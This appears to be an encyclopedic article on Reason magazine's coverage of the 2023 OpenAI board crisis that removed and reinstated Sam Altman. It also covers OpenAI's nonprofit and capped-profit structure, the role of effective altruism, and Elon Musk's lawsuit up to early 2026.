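# Reason magazine on the OpenAI board crisis and OpenAI's restructuring

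## Reason magazine and OpenAI's nonprofit structure

Reason is an American libertarian magazine that began publishing in 1968. It covers politics, technology, culture and commerce in a monthly print edition, a news website, videos and podcasts. Between November 2023 and January 2026, its website carried at least six pieces on OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They relate to three connected disputes: the OpenAI board's dismissal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and his return five days later, co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, and the conversion of OpenAI's business arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported that a jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 because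 he had sued too late.

All three stem from the same arrangement. A charity controlled the company, and the charity's directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors.

### The magazine and its publisher

The Reason Foundation, a nonprofit founded in 1978, publishes the magazine and produces policy research. Its funding comes from donations by individuals, foundations and corporations and from sales of its publications. In its FAQ, the foundation accepts the label "libertarian" and says it is not affiliated with any political party.

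The magazine's motto is "free minds and free markets". The Foundation's principles explain the second half as voluntary dealings between individuals, "choice and competition to achieve the best outcomes", private property, the rule of law and limited government. These principles imply that companies should generally be free to build and sell what they like, with customers and investors judging the result, and that regulators have to justify each intervention. Charities fit these principles because people give to them by choice. The Foundation, itself a voluntary institution, wants such "voluntary institutions to flourish".

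OpenAI is an awkward case for this outlook because a writer could start from the magazine's motto and either defend or oppose the company's nonprofit structure. Investors chose to put money into a company controlled by a charity, so a libertarian can defend the arrangement as a voluntary contract and insist that the parties keep to it. But the contract was meant to weaken the profit motive, which libertarians usually trust more than they trust a committee with good intentions.

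Reason's position on government regulation of AI was much clearer. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War emergency law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. The next day Ronald Bailey, in Reason's *Biden Issues 'A.I. Red Tape Wishlist'*, called it "federal central planning for artificial intelligence". He argued that the cost of compliance would drive out small firms while large ones absorbed it, that the testing rules would grow into a digital version of the slow federal approval process for drugs, and that foreign developers, whom the order did not bind, would catch up. He added that the leading companies were already attacking their own models to find weaknesses, but he praised the order's plan to ease immigration for AI experts. On 1 November, Liz Wolfe (2023),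 in *Safety First*, quoted Bailey's point about foreign competitors with approval and agreed with a description of Britain's AI safety summit as a "doom-obsessed mess". Both writers objected to state compulsion, so their arguments do not settle what to think of a private board with the power to slow down its own company, a question that arose less than three weeks later.

### Six pieces in three formats

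Wolfe, an associate editor, wrote the Reason Roundup, the magazine's weekday morning newsletter, and half of the OpenAI pieces come from it. In order of date:

- 20 November 2023, newsletter. Wolfe (2023), in *My Own Personal Evita*, recounted the firing and the start of the staff revolt, after an opening item on Argentina's presidential election.
- About the same day, podcast. Four editors, Matt Welch, Katherine Mangu-Ward, Nick Gillespie and Peter Suderman, discussed Altman's removal for eight minutes near the end of Reason's *The World's First Libertarian President*, an episode of the weekly Reason Roundtable.
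- 21 November 2023, newsletter. Wolfe (2023), in *OpenAI Basically Unionizes*, covered the employees' threat to resign.
- 22 November 2023, newsletter. Wolfe (2023), in *Don't Trust a Model U.N. Nerd*, reported Altman's return and criticised one of the directors who had removed him.
- 1 May 2025, law blog. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar known for his work on free speech, excerpted a ruling in Musk's suit in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims*.
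- 15 January 2026, law blog. Volokh summarised a later ruling in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Opinion Allowing Elon Musk's Claims Against OpenAI to Go Forward*.

A Roundup item runs to a few hundred words and appears alongside other overnight news. Wolfe's 22 November edition covered Altman, then a hostage deal in Gaza, library closures in New York and her Thanksgiving pies. She based the OpenAI items largely on posts on X, the board's one short statement and other outlets' reporting, and mixed her own opinions with the facts. The items are a good record of what an outsider could know on a given morning and of how one libertarian journalist reacted. They are weak evidence of what happened in the boardroom because, as Wolfe herself pointed out, the directors had explained almost nothing.

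The podcast's speakers are more senior. Mangu-Ward, for example, is listed among the Foundation's officers as vice president for the magazine. But the podcast's discussion of OpenAI is an eight-minute conversation among four people, not an editorial, and Reason's summary of the episode doesn't mention OpenAI, only the Argentine election and the trial of executives from the advertising site Backpage.

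Reason hosts The Volokh Conspiracy, but the blog's contributors are mostly law professors and its masthead ends with the words "Always independent", so nothing in it counts as the magazine's opinion. Volokh's two posts consist mainly of the judge's words or a list of which claims survived. They offer no view on whether OpenAI did wrong, and in the second he wrote that he had not followed the case "closely enough to opine". The posts are more reliable than anything in the newsletter on what the court decided, because a reader can check them line by line against the ruling.

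### What Wolfe and Volokh disclosed

On each of the three mornings, Wolfe told her readers that her husband worked for OpenAI. On 21 November she added that he had signed the letter in which, by her count, 749 of 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Her husband had therefore publicly taken a side in the story she was covering, and he may also have had money at stake. The day before, Wolfe had reproduced an investor's post claiming that OpenAI's staff had just lost billions of dollars in a planned share sale. In her disclosures she did not say whether her husband owned any shares. She was open about the tie, and it does not prove that she was wrong, but her harsher judgments of the board need support from someone without such a tie.

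Volokh's connection was professional. In a 2025 post, he wrote that he had been local counsel on an amicus brief "filed by some former OpenAI employees". In a 2026 post, he wrote that he had been local counsel for Larry Lessig on a brief that Lessig had filed. (An amicus brief is an argument submitted to a court by someone outside the lawsuit. Local counsel is a lawyer admitted to practise where the court sits who assists a colleague from elsewhere.) Someone who read only these two posts might think they referred to two different briefs.

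Volokh's two descriptions almost certainly refer to one filing. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reports that Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request on 11 April 2025 on behalf of twelve former employees. Both descriptions are correct because Lessig was the employees' lawyer. A forum post, *11 former OpenAI employees filed an amicus brief*, records that Volokh had also entered an appearance for the same group.

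Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief, saying that it offered factual assertions and no help with the legal questions before her. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the refusal from a footnote to her ruling on the motions to dismiss. Volokh excerpted that ruling on 1 May and mentioned his part in the brief, but not that the judge had refused it. Unlike Wolfe, whose husband had signed a letter against the nonprofit board, Volokh had helped people who accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins.

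### From charity to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Altman and Musk among its founders. In a history of its structure, OpenAI (2024) said its original goal was to advance digital intelligence "in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. The laboratory had no products or revenue. Donors gave it $137 million in cash, less than a third of which came from Musk, and cloud providers added computing credits and discounts, including at least $50 million each from Microsoft's Azure and Google.

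A charity of this kind has no shareholders, so nobody can claim its surplus, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. Opponents of OpenAI's later restructuring relied heavily on this point. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (April 2025) argued that the founders chose the form deliberately, because they thought the public would suffer if a profit-seeking company were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

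Larger models required more computing power than donations could buy, and by 2019 OpenAI put the cost of reaching AGI at something like $10 billion. Investors who supply such sums expect a share of the profits, which a charity cannot sell them. So in March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees would hold stakes in the subsidiary and collect returns up to a limit fixed in advance, and anything above that would belong to the charity. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake came to be worth $3 billion, the other $2 billion would go to the charity. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

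A limit that high restrains very little until a company has succeeded on a scale that hardly any company reaches. Short of a hundredfold return, a first-round investor in OpenAI wanted what any shareholder wants. If anything was going to protect the mission in the meantime, it was the rules about control, which were strict:

- The charity's board controlled the subsidiary.
- The subsidiary's primary fiduciary duty, meaning the legal duty to act for a particular person or purpose, was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on developing AGI safely and for everyone's benefit.
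- Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake.
- Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, for instance on payouts.

Wolfe therefore described the structure correctly when she said, quoting another source, that the board's duty was to "humanity, not OpenAI investors". OpenAI acknowledged this in 2024, when it complained that the structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. Microsoft, for example, had invested more than $13 billion by 2024 but, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, got no seat on the nonprofit board in exchange.

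The directors could dismiss a chief executive without asking investors or employees, but they could not make either group stay afterwards. The journalist Timothy B. Lee observed in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* that, on paper, OpenAI could use Microsoft's first $1 billion as it saw fit. OpenAI's website even advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But each new model cost more than the last, so OpenAI had to keep coming back for funds, which gave Microsoft leverage that no clause in the agreements could remove. The staff also had leverage because they could leave.

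According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation and still controls the business, although ordinary shares have replaced the capped-profit stakes.

### Effective altruism and the board

Members of the effective altruism movement try to do the most good they can with given resources by comparing causes and charities on evidence rather than giving out of sympathy. Some of them treat the risks of advanced AI as a priority because they think a catastrophe would affect everyone and few people are working to prevent one. The movement's connection with OpenAI dates from the charity's early years.

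The main link was Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to effective altruism and funded chiefly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Understanding AI, it gave OpenAI at least $30 million. If all of that was cash, it was more than a fifth of the $137 million that OpenAI counts in cash donations. Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's executives, sat on OpenAI's board. He resigned to avoid a conflict of interest because his wife was among the group who left OpenAI and started a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. His seat went to Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which began with a $55 million grant from the foundation. Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, also served on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that incubates effective altruist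 projects and received more than $11 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

Lee wrote that he saw nothing improper in these relationships, but that the events of November 2023 were hard to understand without them. The relationships show that people who took AI risk seriously had a significant presence on the board, but they are weaker evidence of why anyone voted as they did. The board had eight members when OpenAI created the capped-profit company, and departures had reduced it to six by November 2023. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were on OpenAI's staff, while Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, were from outside. Removing Altman took four votes, which came from Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever. Lee listed no tie to the movement for either D'Angelo or Sutskever, which limits how much the relationships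 can explain.

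## The firing and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

The four directors who wanted Altman out called him to a meeting at noon on Friday 17 November 2023 and dismissed him. They also removed Brockman, whom they had not invited, from the board, and he then resigned as president. In its only public explanation, the board wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples.

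Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and tried to bring Altman back over the weekend. Late on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, while Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman. OpenAI had its third chief executive in four days by the time Wolfe's first newsletter on the affair went out on Monday morning.

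### Wolfe's changing explanation

On 20 November Wolfe wrote that Altman had lost his job "via board coup, which the unique governance structure of OpenAI allows", but she did not claim to know why the board had acted. A coup is normally a seizure of power by people with no right to it, yet she conceded that these directors had the right to remove him.

Wolfe did offer two clues to the board's motive, but they conflict, and she did not reconcile them. She wrote that Shear was "widely seen as a decel", Silicon Valley slang, usually hostile, for someone who wants AI progress to slow down. She reproduced his September posts saying that if the field was moving at a speed of 10, it should aim for 1 or 2. Directors who chose him might well have wanted to slow down themselves. But she also quoted Shear's denial that the board had removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". He had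 only just arrived and was presumably relying on what the directors had told him.

Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published the same day, collected other explanations that were already circulating. Sutskever had told staff on Saturday that the removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits everyone, which some employees took as a complaint about speed. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told them that the cause was a "breakdown in communication", not malfeasance or anything to do with safety. Platformer also pointed to Altman's outside projects, including his effort to raise billions of dollars for a new AI chip company, which could speed up AI development considerably. It asked what he had told the board about the company, so a possible reason for the board's complaint about candour was already public.

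By Tuesday the staff revolt had become the main story. Wolfe reported that 749 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed the letter threatening to leave, up from 550 of 700, or 79%, in a count she had reproduced a day earlier. Microsoft had offered a job to anyone who left, so the threat was credible and the signatories had less to lose by leaving than in an ordinary resignation.

Sutskever was one of the signatories, though he had voted for the dismissal four days before. Wolfe based her second explanation on his change of sides. Some people supposed that Altman had done something serious that the board was keeping quiet, but she thought Sutskever's reversal made this less likely. She thought it favoured either "a power play by the board" or a dispute over how fast to commercialise the technology. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien,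 2026) reports that Sutskever testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. This weakens Wolfe's inference, because a director could sign for that reason and still think his original complaint was serious.

Wolfe then singled out a take on X as "perhaps best". An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" had contrasted the benevolence of Microsoft, kept in line by ordinary market incentives, with "the total destructive power of a nonprofit board armed with good intentions". Wolfe took this to mean that a nonprofit set up to restrain profit-seeking does not necessarily produce the best outcome. That is a much weaker claim than roon's, and few people would dispute it.

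News of Altman's return came on Wednesday. Shear left, and D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. OpenAI announced that the new board would also include a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Wolfe now thought that the board's complaint about candour had been "no cover for a smoking gun". It looked to her like the culmination of "petty drama" and of tensions between people who wanted to slow AI down because they thought it endangered humanity and people who "see its value and want to forge ahead".

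In two days Wolfe had gone from reporting no stated reason for the firing to attributing it to a quarrel about the speed of AI development. Her new evidence was a New York Times report that Altman had clashed with Toner over a research paper. That showed friction between Altman and one director, but not why four directors voted to fire him. Wolfe did not return to Shear's denial, which counted against her new account. She also divided the two camps too neatly. Even Shear, her example of a decel, had written in September that nobody could learn to build safe AI without experiments, and that experiments required progress.

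### Toner, McCauley and effective altruism

Wolfe spent most of her third newsletter criticizing Toner, calling her a "31-year-old former Model U.N. kid from Australia" and saying that many critics thought her underqualified. (Model U.N. is an exercise in which students play diplomats.) She also cited Toner's nine months in Beijing and a Foreign Affairs article in which Toner had argued that China was too far behind for regulation to end America's lead. Wolfe contrasted this with Altman's warning that stifling American AI would have geopolitical consequences. Toner and Altman did disagree about policy, and a libertarian would probably side with Altman, but nobody has produced evidence that the disagreement led to his dismissal.

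The paper, which Toner and her co-authors wrote for policymakers, mattered more. Wolfe described it as critical of OpenAI's safety efforts and complimentary about Anthropic's, which fits the passage that angered Altman but not the whole paper. The summary published by CSET, Toner's research centre at Georgetown, defines the paper's subject as "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. For example, a government or company that wants others to believe its promises about AI can commit itself in public or pay for testing facilities in advance. One of the paper's three case studies dealt with companies releasing language models. It used Anthropic as an example because the company had held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something comparable, and it contrasted this with the rush that followed ChatGPT.

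Like Altman, Sutskever objected to the article. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces part of his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025, in which he said he had found the article a strange thing for an OpenAI director to write, "not far from obviously inappropriate", and had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. Within weeks he nonetheless voted with her to remove Altman.

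Wolfe's most damaging point was that Toner had "allegedly" said the board's duty was to humanity and that destroying the company could be consistent with that duty. The Daily Beast reported that the employees' letter made the same accusation. Sutskever has since confirmed the substance. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her wording as even blunter. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

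Toner stood by the point. According to *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023), she said an OpenAI lawyer had told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once, because the company might collapse. She answered that even a collapse might "align with the mission". This was a sound statement of a director's duty under OpenAI's structure, but a bad mistake as a reply to frightened executives during a staff revolt, because it gave employees a line to quote against the board. Wolfe's subheading, "The board should destroy the company?", turned a claim about what the mission permitted into something closer to a plan.

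Wolfe's charge about qualifications has some support, but it applies better to the board as a whole than to Toner. Sutskever testified that the directors rushed the process because they were inexperienced "in board matters". D'Angelo cast the same vote as Toner, and Wolfe mentioned his return to the board without commenting on his competence. Toner's field was AI policy, and her career in it continued to advance. By the time of ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), she was running her research centre as interim executive director.

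Wolfe never used the words "effective altruism" in the three newsletters, and the reading list Reason published with its podcast on the firing does not name the movement either. Other outlets immediately linked the board to it. Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement and that Sutskever's position was unclear. Wolfe's description of people who believe that AI imperils humanity fits many effective altruists, so readers who knew the background could have recognized the movement.

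The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published a column titled *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI*. It said the "real story" may have been the board's worries about AI safety, which it attributed to effective altruism's "outsized influence" in Silicon Valley. It added that the movement's leaders were prone to ethical lapses. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, went further and blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in a passage that Robison quotes. Wolfe was more careful, describing a dispute about speed without tracing it to a movement. All three supposed that fear of AI had moved the directors to act.

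The best evidence for that suspicion became public two years later. Sutskever testified that during the weekend after the firing, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would run the combined company. He did not know which company had approached the other. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea but the other directors were "a lot more supportive," and he recalled Toner as the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The episode suggests that Toner cared less about OpenAI's independence than about who would build AGI. But it took place after the firing, when executives were warning of collapse, so it is weak evidence of why she voted to fire Altman.

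Sutskever's account of the preparations suggests that the effort to remove Altman did not originate in the effective altruism movement. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The independent directors asked him for supporting evidence, and he thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo had a known tie to effective altruism. The complaint did not start with Toner and McCauley, though their votes were necessary and their outlook may have made them more willing to risk the company.

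### What the directors had against Altman

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. The firm ruled out product safety, the pace of development and OpenAI's finances as causes. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

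WilmerHale worked for a committee of the board that had replaced Altman's critics, and OpenAI released only a summary of the review. The conclusion that Altman did not have to be removed suited that committee. The finding about pace is easier to believe, because Altman's opponents agree with it. When Toner left the board in late November 2023, she wrote on X that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She also had a motive to say this, because she had been treated as a symbol of AI pessimism for nearly two weeks. Still, people on both sides of a bitter dispute have rejected the explanation that Wolfe preferred on 22 November, and nobody who took part in the vote has supported it.

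Toner explained the loss of trust in a podcast interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she accused Altman of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She said the directors learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. Inside OpenAI the launch had counted as a low-key research preview, which may be why nobody told them. She said that after her paper came out, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board, while they were already discussing whether to fire him. According to Gizmodo, she also said that two executives had brought screenshots to the board in October 2023 and said they did not believe Altman would change.

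Toner repeated much of this at the 2026 trial, including the point about ChatGPT, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported. She told the jury there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave a similar account in a recorded deposition, describing "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour and the board's "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati, who had tried to bring Altman back in 2023, testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

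Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He used a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the board's discussions] disappear".

The memo looked much less solid, however, when OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about it. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, and when the lawyer asked why, he said it had not occurred to him. One allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in November 2023. Musk's lawyer contended at the trial that Altman had skipped a safety review and falsely told colleagues that none was necessary. Sutskever had believed something like this when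 he wrote the memo, but he testified that he did not know whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

So Sutskever and Murati are not independent witnesses on everything in the memo. Sutskever also still held a stake in OpenAI, which had gained value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. These interests would tempt him to protect OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible and his criticism of the board's process somewhat less so.

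Altman rejected the accusations, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The new directors had defended him in 2024, writing that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). Their experience with him cannot settle how he had treated their predecessors.

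Wolfe's guesses were only partly right. There was no smoking gun, if that means a single act that explained everything. "Petty drama" fits parts of the memo, which describes old rivalries among executives. But a board of part-time directors depends on what the chief executive tells it, and four of them had concluded that they could not rely on his word. For a charity meant to restrain its own company, this was a failure of the main safeguard. Safety was part of the same problem. McCauley testified that she worried about the board's oversight because the stakes for AI safety were about to rise, a view one can hold without wanting anyone to slow down.

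The term "power play" in her second newsletter has held up better. Sutskever testified that he had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) also reports that he had discussed the removal with Murati "for a long time". He was counting votes, as anyone who wants a board to dismiss a chief executive must, and he may still have had good reasons.

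### The power of a nonprofit board

On the first morning, Wolfe quoted a forecast by the investor Jason Calacanis that OpenAI would lose half its employees, its lead of 12 to 18 months and 90% of its valuation in 2024. That would have cut the $90 billion valuation he mentioned to $9 billion. He was almost certainly wrong, because Ortutay and O'Brien put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, and reaching that from $9 billion would have required almost 95-fold growth in under two and a half years. He made the forecast when Altman seemed to have gone for good, two days before the board gave way.

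The board's retreat also bears on roon's remark about destructive power, because the nonprofit board could have brought OpenAI down in November 2023 and chose not to. WilmerHale found that the directors did not expect to destabilise the company, and Sutskever had not expected the staff to "feel strongly either way". Once they understood the danger, they gave in. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, argued that they proved their good faith by giving up their own seats rather than letting the company dissolve.

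In an essay for The Economist in May 2024, which Hetzner quotes, Toner and McCauley wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. Their experience had convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This was nearly the opposite of the lesson drawn by Wolfe, who worried that a well-intentioned board had too much power over a business. Toner and McCauley thought the business had too much power over the board, and they wanted government regulation to provide the oversight that the board could not. The new directors replied that they too favoured effective regulation, but denied that safety concerns had made Altman's removal necessary.

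Legal scholars have since developed both positions. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’*, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School criticise arrangements that let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to sacrifice, and compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such companies will drift towards profit anyway, because limits on shareholders do not reduce other stakeholders' power.

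The five days in November fit the Harvard Law Review's argument better. The directors had every formal power they needed, but they lost because nearly all the employees, many of whom expected to sell shares at a $90 billion valuation, could leave for Microsoft. Later events also gave some support to Toner and McCauley. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that the company dissolved her team at the end of that year and that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in safety.

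But the board also made itself much easier to defeat. It gave Microsoft and the staff no warning and no examples of what Altman had done, and by staying silent, it let him become, in Platformer's words, the "protagonist and hero of this story". If the directors had published even two or three of the incidents they later described under oath, they might have kept some employees on their side. Nobody can tell from this one case whether a better-prepared board would have held out against the same financial pressure.

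## Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk accused OpenAI of accepting his donations on a promise to stay a nonprofit and then using them to build a business. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of the company. The litigation lasted more than two years and ended, at least for now, without a decision on who was right.

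### The donations and the alleged promise

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to the figure used at the trial, though a March 2025 ruling put the total above $44 million. According to the January 2026 ruling, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the money included quarterly gifts of $5 million, and $12.7 million for office space up to September 2020. No signed agreement set terms for the money, so Musk had to build his case on emails and the founders' words and actions.

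The most important emails date from September 2017, when the founders had realised that donations would not pay for AGI and were arguing about a new structure. Musk told the others to start something of their own or carry on with the nonprofit. He said he would give nothing more until they committed to stay, because otherwise he would be "just being a fool" who was funding their start-up for free. Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through one of Musk's employees.

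In private notes that Musk's lawyers obtained during the case, Brockman wrote in November 2017 that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He added that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and switched three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk.

These notes are the best evidence that the founders misled Musk. They are weaker evidence that his gifts were conditional because, as OpenAI's lawyers pointed out, he had already given most of the money by then. An assurance in late 2017 cannot have persuaded Musk to make a gift in 2016, but it may have persuaded him to make the payments of just under $10 million for office space after he left the board in February 2018.

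OpenAI countered that Musk had been willing to commercialise the laboratory himself. In February 2018 he proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", although he had insisted during the 2017 talks that it remain philanthropic. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *Federal judge denies Elon Musk’s request to block OpenAI for-profit conversion* that he had wanted to be chief executive, and that two co-founders objected that he would hold too much power. This evidence does more to explain the quarrel than to refute Musk's claim, because a donor who wants control can still attach a condition to his money. But the evidence, along with his decision to start a competitor, xAI, in 2023, makes it harder to believe that he cared most about keeping OpenAI a nonprofit.

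### The first filings and the $97.4 billion bid

Musk first sued in a San Francisco court in early 2024. In his complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), he called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. He also argued that taxpayers had lost out and that other start-ups would copy OpenAI by raising money as a charity and changing status once they had something to sell. Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns* reports that he dropped this suit and filed a new one in federal court in August 2024. By November the new suit had 26 claims, with xAI among the plaintiffs and Microsoft among the defendants.

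Musk then asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company before the trial. To get one, a plaintiff usually has to show that he is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm that a later judgment could not repair.

While she was considering the request, Musk and a group of investors bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets on 10 February 2025. Altman refused at once (Clark and Metz, 2025, *Altman says ‘no thank you’ to reported Musk bid for OpenAI*), and the board's unanimous rejection became public four days later (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025, *‘OpenAI is not for sale’*). Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI* interpreted the bid as an attempt to obstruct the conversion. OpenAI would have to pay its charity a fair price for giving up control, and a public offer of that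 size made a low price hard to defend.

OpenAI sent Musk's offer letter to the judge as proof that he was inconsistent, since he was asking her to forbid any transfer of the charity's assets while trying to buy them. His lawyers called the letter irrelevant, but it was relevant at least to the injunction. Musk had told the court that the harm was the abuse of donations and tax deductions, because OpenAI had developed technology with tax-subsidised money and then transferred it to for-profit companies. His own bid would also have taken the technology out of the charity.

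The judge refused the injunction on 4 March. She wrote in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that the bid for OpenAI "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm", though her decision did not depend on it. The central issue was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which legally binds donated assets to a stated charitable purpose. She called this a "toss-up" because the emails were suggestive, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered taking OpenAI for-profit himself. At a hearing she had remarked that tens of millions of dollars was a lot to hand over "on a handshake".

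The ruling partly favoured Musk. The judge wrote that if a trust existed, protecting it would be in the public interest, and that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does serious and irreparable harm. She offered an early trial on that part of the case and put the rest on hold. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, was more sceptical about the trust when she spoke to Fortune (2025). She compared Musk to a parent who cannot control whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking.

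### Volokh's posts and the two rulings

Volokh's first post, on The Volokh Conspiracy, appeared on 1 May 2025, the day the judge ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. He quoted her reasoning on two contract claims. One alleged an express contract, which the parties put into words. Both sides agreed that no single document contained such a contract, and the judge rejected Musk's argument that emails from 2015 to 2019 amounted to one. The other alleged an implied-in-fact contract, which a court infers from the parties' conduct. The judge let this claim proceed because Musk had adequately alleged that such a contract existed and that OpenAI had broken it and harmed him.

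Volokh added that some claims, including fraud and unjust enrichment, had survived while others had failed. He explained that on a motion to dismiss, the court decides only whether the plaintiffs have "plausibly alleged something legally actionable". A decision on whether OpenAI had in fact broken a contract or committed fraud was "still in the future".

This was accurate, and the warning was useful because readers can easily mistake headlines about a case "going forward" for a finding against the defendant. Volokh's choice of excerpt proved less useful, because the implied-contract claim never reached the jury. The judge made Musk choose between overlapping claims, and in October 2025 he dropped that one in favour of unjust enrichment. The charitable-trust claim, which became the centre of the trial, also survived in May, but Volokh did not mention it by name. Gonzalez Rogers dealt with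 it in one sentence of her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), referring back to her March ruling.

By January 2026 both sides had gathered evidence, and OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that a judge grants when the important facts are not in real dispute. On 15 January the judge denied OpenAI's request and granted part of Microsoft's.

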